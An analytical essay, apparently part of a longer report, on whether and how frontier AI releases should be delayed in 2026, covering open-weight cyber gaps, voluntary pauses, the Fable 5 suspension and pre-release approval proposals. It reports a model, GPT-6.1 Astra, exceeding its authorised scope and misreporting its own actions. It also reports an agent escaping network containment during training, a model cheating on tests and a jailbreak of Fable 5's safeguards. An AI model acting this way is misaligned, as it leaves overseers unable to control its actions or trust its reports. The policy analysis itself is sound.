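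The game also has only one attacker, who wants to do as much damage as possible, so it cannot show what happens when easy access brings in thousands of amateurs. Its defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and its developer gives full weight to defenders' losses. A real company may care more about its own revenue and choose a different window. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not base the cost of delay on public data, and they report how the best window changes as that cost varies.

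In Commey's model, attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which rules out events that help both at once. This assumption is especially doubtful for AI, because the publication of a strong open-weight model helps both.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models take time to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. That time is a rough upper limit on how long withholding a model can hold back anyone able to run an open-weight one. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. In October 2025 it had estimated three months.

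Two government bodies have measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks against company networks, though AISI considers the evidence from the long attacks weaker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on cyber tasks, but put the gap in overall capability at about six months.

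GLM-5.3, which came out in August, shows how much the answer depends on the test:

- **About four months.** On a test of attacks against part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview, announced in April, in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic ran the comparison and has a commercial interest in the subject.
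- **Six to seven months.** This is the estimate of Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.
- **About eight months.** The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multistage attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

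A gap of four to seven months before an open-weight equivalent arrives limits the defender-first window, however long the developer is willing to wait. With m at 2 and a at 0.95, defenders have a 42 per cent chance of finishing first if the equivalent arrives after four months, and 56 per cent if it arrives after seven. Even if attackers had no other way to get a substitute, the chances would be only 49 and 69 per cent. The 168-day window that *The Oracle's Gambit* suggests for Mythos Preview would have run from April until late September, ending more than three weeks after GLM-5.3 came out.

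The limit is only approximate. Sophisticated attackers may get a stolen copy sooner. But developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of closed ones, so withholding a model from everyone might lengthen the gap. Some open-weight models are also hard to run. According to Commey, the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised processors, which would exclude most amateurs using their own equipment.

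Price is less of an obstacle for people who rent access. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opportunistic attackers may therefore also get a usable substitute within months, whereas Commey assigns them a near-zero rate of substitution.

In the later tests, even GLM-5.3 trailed by several months on most measures. This suggests that Uren (2026), one of the commentators who conclude that withholding is pointless, was premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had already closed the gap. Defenders can use those months to find and repair vulnerabilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 with Mythos Preview,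 though repairs lagged far behind at first.

Once an open-weight equivalent exists, defenders can use it too. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Another commentator, Papadatos, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. They disagree about how much protection wider access would provide, which is one of the six unmeasured quantities in Commey's model.

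Commey recommends tying a defender-first window to progress in defence, such as tested repairs and protected systems, and not just to the calendar. The developer would also reconsider its decision if a comparable foreign model appeared, if running such models became much cheaper, or if defenders failed to deploy the promised protection.

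## Companies that withhold models on their own

In 2026, the company that would lose sales by waiting usually decided how long a defender-first window should last. OpenAI cancelled the release of one model in September, and Anthropic disclosed several delays in November, though both companies have rivals that may not wait.

### The cost of waiting alone

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that needs more safety work. In this invented example, each earns 10 if both wait or both release. If only one releases, it takes customers worth 4 from the other. Releasing early also costs a company 3 on average, because its model may cause an accident.

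| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 11 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 11, B gets 6 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

Both companies would prefer 10 each to 7 each. But A does better by releasing early whatever B does. A gets 11 instead of 10 if B waits, and 7 instead of 6 if B releases early. B is in the same position, so both release early and get 7. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

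The next table shows what one company gets when customers care more about safety, or when an accident damages both companies.

| Situation | Both wait | Release alone | Wait alone | Both release | Better choice for each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 11 | 6 | 7 | Release early |
| Customers reward caution, so only 2 moves | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | Wait |
| Each early release costs both companies 3 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 4 | Release early |

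Customers who reward caution can make it worthwhile for a company to withhold a model while its competitors release theirs, because they reduce the business it loses by waiting. In this example, waiting is better whenever that lost business is worth less than the expected cost of an accident.

Company A still gains from releasing early even if an accident would hurt the whole industry. Early release adds 3 to A's own costs and wins 4 from B, a net gain of 1. However, both companies now have more to gain from a rule that binds them both, since it would bring each of them 10 instead of 4. Anthropic warned of this kind of shared damage in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the prospectus said that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping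 regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault.

Seeing what a rival does helps if the companies expect many more launches. Suppose each waits as long as the other does, but releases early from then on once the other has. In the original example, A then gains 1 by releasing early once but loses 3 at every later launch. This threat works only if B can tell that A skipped its safety work, and most of that work is not public even though the launch is.

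The threat also fails if a company thinks the current race will decide everything, because it then has no later launches to lose. Anthropic may partly see the race this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks rewards for caution are stronger than people assume. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But this is his own account, and a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety work whether or not it affected their decision.

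In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and notes that the race Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway. The delay also gave the company credibility with people worried about AI safety. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected he had made the right decision, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

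### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its own actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* give more detail.

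| What OpenAI examined | How GPT-6.1 Astra did |
|---|---|
| Staying within the authorised task | Worse. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe |
| Reporting its own actions | Worse. It did not always say accurately what it had and had not done |
| Finishing difficult tasks | Better. It was less likely to stop early, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness" |

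The improvement and the faults may be related. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a payroll program, and the agent needs a password it doesn't have. A less persistent agent would give up, while a very persistent one might search a colleague's files for the password. If it then reports only that the program works, the user won't know about the search. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

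OpenAI did not say publicly how often the model misbehaved, so outsiders cannot judge how far it fell short of the standard. Comparison with the previous model is also a weak standard unless that model was safe enough. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier in September, was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A new model could do better than GPT-6 Astra on that test and still be worse than the older ones.

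Digital Trends reports that after the cancellation OpenAI would investigate why the behaviour had worsened and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. In late October, thezvi was still waiting for a version 6.2. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the cause. OpenAI would therefore need new tests to show that a repaired version was better.

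The cancellation followed disappointing test results and was separate from a pause that OpenAI had announced three days earlier. That pause followed a containment failure on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline got around network restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. Mint notes that the agent was not running on GPT-6.1 Astra.

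The cancellation is fairly strong evidence that a company will sometimes withhold a model because of a bad result shortly before launch. Customers lost less than they might have, because they could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

### Anthropic's four measures

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an essay describing four measures that delay different things.

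| Measure | What has to wait | Stated reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on general releases | Public access to new frontier models | The misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough | When the classifiers have improved |
| Limit on internal use | Full use of one frontier model by Anthropic's staff | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No public date |
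| Delay to pretraining | The first and largest stage of training the next model | Better protection of the weights, and better alignment with what people intend | January 2027, or later if progress is too slow |
| Waiting period | Use of a newly trained model that advances the frontier in research to make future models more capable | Time for people to study the new model | 14 days after training |

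Some press reports confused the release hold with the training delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the release hold and the limit on internal use, but then says both last six weeks, which is the length of the pretraining delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly treats the hold and the delay as separate decisions.

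Of the four, the hold on general releases is closest to the proposal to delay deployment, because Anthropic is withholding finished models until a safeguard improves. The hold does not require the company to disclose data or algorithms. Anthropic released the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the hold either began later or did not cover them.

The limit on internal use addresses METR's point that a company can cause harm with an unreleased model. Employees could still use the model in some ways while Anthropic strengthened its controls, much as OpenAI had done with its long-running model in July.

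The pretraining delay is different because nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist yet. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to require tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models and was reviewing its training data and tasks.

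The 14-day waiting period is an experiment meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. Safety and security research is exempt if Anthropic has found the new model safe to use internally. Two weeks is not long for studying a frontier model, and Amodei wants the law to require considerably more.

### What the companies gave up

How much a six-week delay matters depends on how close the competitors are. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a company leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half its lead. Amodei also says that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks would be about an eighth to a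 quarter of that lead.

These fractions are accurate only if starting six weeks late means finishing six weeks late. Anthropic may recover some of the time, since its smaller experiments continue and their results could make the main run more efficient. It could also lose more time if it extends the delay in January.

Before the essay appeared, Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that caution "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the previous quarter had come from models less than six months old, which gives it a strong reason to launch new models often.

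Releasing too soon can be expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that it might discover a model's abilities only after deployment and have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". A prospectus must list many risks to investors, so neither warning shows how large the costs are.

Rivals continued to release models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI said in November that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Both companies have a motive to stress such losses, because a delay that hurts them makes their caution look more sincere and supports their case for rules that would also bind competitors.

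At first sight, the stock market suggests that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But several other things could explain the rise:

- The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. As Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains, funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it.
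- The price was already recovering. It had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, and by the last close before the essay it was about a quarter higher.
- The shares were very volatile. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that they moved between about $74 and $123 within little more than a week.
- The essay contained other news. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day after Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, Mynavi News reports.

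Investors had also known since October that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, because it was in the prospectus. The share price is therefore poor evidence of whether investors reward or punish caution.

### Can outsiders check a voluntary delay?

The technology newsletter Tech Trenches calls Anthropic's training delay "a pause you cannot see". Nobody outside the company saw the original start date in November or will see the day training begins. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The newsletter makes the same complaint about the 14-day period, because the essay does not mention anyone checking which research uses the new model.

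The prospectus gives some independent reason to believe Anthropic. In it, the company said that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", and false statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. The prospectus is much weaker evidence that the delay made the next model safer.

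Embedded evaluators with access to Anthropic's computing records could confirm when training started and whether the new model took part in forbidden research during its first two weeks. If Anthropic also gave them its planned dates and safety conditions in advance, it could not quietly lower its standard later. These steps would answer the complaint about secrecy, but Anthropic would still set its own conditions.

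Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards legislation. The Carnegie Endowment similarly argues that voluntary commitments can test a rule in practice before a government adopts it. On this view, a short delay that Anthropic might have made anyway can still be useful if regulators learn from it what to require and how to check it.

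Barez welcomed OpenAI's cancellation but similarly said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

### Anthropic's changed pledge to pause

A company that sets its own conditions can also change them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. The policy divided the dangers and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, so that it would know the next level before building a more dangerous model.

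In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had removed an earlier safety commitment and had not published the detailed warning tests that the company once required for level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4. A marked-up document on Anthropic's website showed the change, but the main version history did not mention it.

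A larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports the new policy's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out safety research.

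This is the problem of waiting alone, with the added claim that the public would also be worse off. That claim depends on whether the safety gained from having a careful company at the frontier outweighs how much its competition speeds everyone up. Amodei admits this tension, writing that Anthropic can influence others most when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The argument better explains why a company would continue training than why it would release a model whose safety is in doubt. A company that withholds a finished model can still study it and use it for safety research. The lost revenue may eventually limit that research, but Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could afford a delay of a few months more easily than most companies.

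Anthropic still delayed training its next model later that year, after it had dropped the pledge. But under the pledge, outsiders knew in advance what the company had promised to do if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. Now they have to wait for Anthropic to announce each decision.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI writes that it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It proposes shared capability thresholds for all frontier developers. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before continuing past each one.

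If every company had to stop at the same threshold, none would have to wait alone. To decide when a model has reached one, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next, and:

Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2.

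Perplexity can register small improvements, whereas a model may suddenly go from failing a difficult task to completing it. But to compare their results fairly, companies would have to use the same text, keep it out of their training data, and allow for the different ways their models divide it into tokens. Perplexity can also miss abilities that a model gains later, when it learns to carry out tasks or use tools, so companies would need other evaluations to detect them.

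For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. It says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This matters because a user who relies on an agent's own reports, which were inaccurate in GPT-6.1 Astra's case, may not notice that the agent has exceeded its instructions.

OpenAI published its perplexity results over time as a first step, although it considers them commercially sensitive. This lets rivals see some of its progress, which could help companies willing to wait for each other. But Tech Trenches points out that the proposal sets no numerical threshold, no timetable and no body to enforce it. A company that refused to join could still release early and take customers from those that waited.

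## Release that depends on outside approval

OpenAI's shared thresholds would bind only the companies that accepted them, whereas pre-release approval would bind every company, because none could release a model until an outside body agreed. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define this kind of rule as one in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, works this way.

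Many rules require testing or give a regulator a veto, but not both. A duty to test a model and report the results gives nobody the power to stop its release, and a licence that any company can get by filling in a form produces no evidence of safety. Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and a veto reinforce each other. Companies test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants more evidence before a launch than the companies do. A company that will need more approvals later also has a reason to behave well. That incentive should be strong in AI, since companies such as Anthropic earn most of their revenue from their newest models.

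### Approving a harmful model, refusing a good one

An approval body can err by approving a harmful model or by refusing a good one. With the same tests, a stricter standard approves fewer harmful models but refuses more good ones. If a regulator reviews 200 models, of which 10 would do serious harm, a stricter standard would stop more of those 10 but also more of the other 190.

| Standard | Harmful models approved | Good models refused |
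|---|---|---|
| Lenient (80% of harmful models fail, and 10% of good ones) | 2 | 19 |
| Strict (90% of harmful models fail, and 30% of good ones) | 1 | 57 |

The strict standard keeps one more harmful model off the market but refuses 38 more good ones. That is not worthwhile if the harmful model gives poor tax advice, but it probably is if the model could help someone start an epidemic, so a sensible regulator would set different standards for different risks. Better tests can reduce both errors. If 90 per cent of harmful models failed but only 10 per cent of good ones did, the regulator would approve one harmful model and refuse 19 good ones.

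The thalidomide disaster showed the harm of letting an unsafe drug reach the market, but patients have also lost years of life to slow reviews. A regulator is likely to fear another thalidomide more, because its victims are easier to identify. However, an AI developer that is refused approval can repair the model and apply again, while nobody can take back an approval once the developer has published the weights.

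### Why medicines are easier to approve

Carpenter and Ezell examined what makes approval workable for medicines and whether frontier AI has the same features.

| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product | A molecule, which stays the same | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Known companies | A sponsor submits each application | A few well-known developers, but many companies that adapt and deploy their models |
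| Risks that tests can measure | Known harms, such as liver damage, in large trials | Some harms that nobody has seen or imagined |
| Tests that the regulator can observe | Trials registered in advance and run in hospitals | Tests inside companies, with inconsistent records |
| Unapproved products that are hard to hide | Insurers and doctors rarely use them | Large training runs need large data centres, but foreign or smaller projects may escape notice |

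They consider the most serious of these problems to be the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Researchers running a drug trial can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients, but AI testers can't count the catastrophes a model causes, so they have to imagine ways in which one might happen. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis also relied on imagined scenarios, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

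The comparison with medicines also fails for rejected products. A rejected medicine can sit on a shelf at little risk to anyone, but someone could steal a rejected AI model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval for some training runs as well as for release.

The paper dates from 2024, and measurement has since become easier for at least one risk, cyberattacks. Testers can now count the software flaws a model finds and the working attacks it builds. No comparable count exists for the risk that people lose control of a model. An approval rule might therefore work for cyberattacks years before it works for every risk.

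The rules for medicines also took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the US government inspect medicines and remove them only after they went on sale. The government began reviewing medicines before sale in the 1930s, and a law requiring proof of effectiveness came only in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could similarly learn what to measure from lighter AI rules, but they warn that a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned this. Even a mature system has gaps, and they cite a study of medicines the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

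### The executive order of 2 June

Before June 2026, the US government already tested some models ahead of release, but only when developers chose to submit them. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Participating developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government.

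The order refers to 30 days before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before general release. Trusted partners may have a model for weeks or months before the public does. The 30 days therefore limit how long the government has a model to itself, and are a poor guide to how long the public will wait.

The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. It lacks both parts of approval as Carpenter and Ezell define it, since companies can decline the tests and nobody can veto a release because of them. An earlier version may have been more demanding, as the government reportedly cut the period from 90 days after lobbying (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports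 that the White House had postponed a nearly identical order in late May.

The National Security Agency (NSA) and other security agencies got the main role in testing, rather than CAISI, the Commerce Department office that was already testing models. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* says officials reportedly told CAISI days later to stop publishing its evaluations. Secrecy has a purpose, since a published test of hacking ability might help both attackers and developers who want to train for it. But *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) points out that the benchmarks may never become public. Customers would then have no way to know what tests a model had passed.

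### Claude Fable 5

A week later, Anthropic released a model that the government would suspend within three days.

| Date, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Selected partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. |
| 11 June | Amazon told officials that its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut down both models for everyone. |
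| 26 June | The department let a limited group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The department lifted the restrictions. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned. |

The government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. Under US rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology in the United States can also count as an export. The directive therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so complying meant closing the service to Americans too.

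#### The evidence and the replies

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The model found a few already known flaws and, for one of them, also wrote code showing how an attacker could use it.

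Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had found the same flaws and that all eight models it tried had reproduced the attack code. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models, and two OpenAI models. Anthropic also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and that suspending every model with a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases.

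Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, she says that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that defenders ordinarily ask, and that defenders need models that answer them. Dozens of other security specialists also questioned the government's concerns, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026).

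The best argument for the government's concern is Anthropic's own earlier judgment that a version without the safeguards was too dangerous for the public. The safety of Fable 5 therefore depended on the safeguards. The Center for AI Safety reasons that if people could easily get around them, the public model might be dangerous in the same way. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the report as an isolated case, and that there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

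On the public evidence, the Amazon bypass did not give attackers anything they lacked. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government may have known more than it published. Anthropic seems to have asked how much this bypass added to what people could already do, while officials may have seen it as a warning that other bypasses would follow. A regulator would have to decide beforehand which of these concerns matters.

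Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves to the attacker, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon bypass would score low on added ability. But Anthropic proposed the scale after the dispute, and its partners also sell AI, so a regulator should not simply adopt it.

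#### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. According to Anthropic, the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, so the safeguard depends on their lack of detail as well as on the block rate. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

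Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" on 26 June, as Axios' *Scoop* reports. In a letter of 30 June, he told the company that it no longer needed an export licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Neither quoted passage gives a standard that the model had failed on 12 June and met on 30 June. The public learned about the changes mainly from Anthropic, the company under investigation.

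The suspension was harder on customers than a delay before launch would have been. Automated work stopped halfway through, and companies hurried to replace Fable 5 with other models, including cheaper Chinese ones. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected. If so, the officials who ordered the suspension could have asked for more testing before launch, with much less disruption.

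### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

The White House offices that advise on cybersecurity and on science and technology asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

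OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the launch was limited to about 20 partners, with the government approving each customer, and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI says only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The wider release followed in July.

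According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the strongest version had not crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted the restriction as a short-term step but objected to making such a process permanent because that "keeps the best tools" from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. It also gave its own reason for a phased release, writing that tests could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

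OpenAI's customers had less to complain about than Anthropic's, because they could keep working with the old model during the few weeks they waited for the new one. OpenAI had also shown the model to the government for about a month before the preview, so part of the review happened while the company was still preparing the launch. However, the restriction had a weaker legal basis because it was a request. A company that had just seen what happened to Fable 5 might still not feel free to refuse.

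The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Reports listed in Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* describe it as final by 3 August, with voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. The framework gave companies a more regular process than a telephone call, but it neither gave the government a statutory power to refuse a release nor removed the export controls that the government had used in June.

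### What the 2026 proposals would change

Anthropic had published its own plan on 10 June, the day after it released Fable 5. The plan (Anthropic, 2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could increase the other three dangers.

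In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced another plan, the FRONTIER Act, which would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check AI companies' safety claims. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) describes the bill and proposes a stricter alternative. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, and OpenAI proposed its shared thresholds.

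| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block | For how long | What developers or testers disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | The developer, with a review by an independent evaluator | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Until the developer corrects the violation | Public test summaries and risk reports, and serious incidents to the government within 15 days |
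| FRONTIER Act (July) | Licensed private auditors | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | No required wait before release | Auditors report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours |
| Third Way (August) | CAISI or licensed private auditors | CAISI or the auditors | No fixed period, but a decision must have a time limit | Evaluations, as openly as practicable |
| Amodei's principles (November) | Government bodies or licensed third parties | The authorities, under a set procedure | Until the model meets the standard | Serious incidents to the public, and employee-level access for evaluators |
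| OpenAI's thresholds (November) | The developer has to show that its safeguards are sufficient | No named body | Until the safeguards are sufficient | OpenAI has published its perplexity results as a first step |

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review of up to 30 days, the same maximum as in the executive order.

Third Way's is the only proposal in the table that clearly requires approval before release, since a model that failed its review could not go on sale. Anthropic's June framework allows release by default. The agency would look for specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The FRONTIER Act would also leave the decision to launch with the company unless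 an auditor raised an alarm. Sexton criticises the Act for not requiring anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

The difference matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose an evaluator has tested a model for a month and still cannot tell whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The company would have to wait under an approval rule, but under Anthropic's framework the agency might have no grounds to act, because the evaluator has not found a significant risk.

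Anthropic's framework would have made the June directive harder to issue. One option would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so Amazon's report would have been enough only if it led an evaluator to find a significant risk of catastrophe. Another option would make the agency go to court, except that it could respond to imminent dangers with temporary restrictions, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. These limits would protect a company from a weak or politically motivated accusation, but they would also slow down a regulator that was right about the risk.

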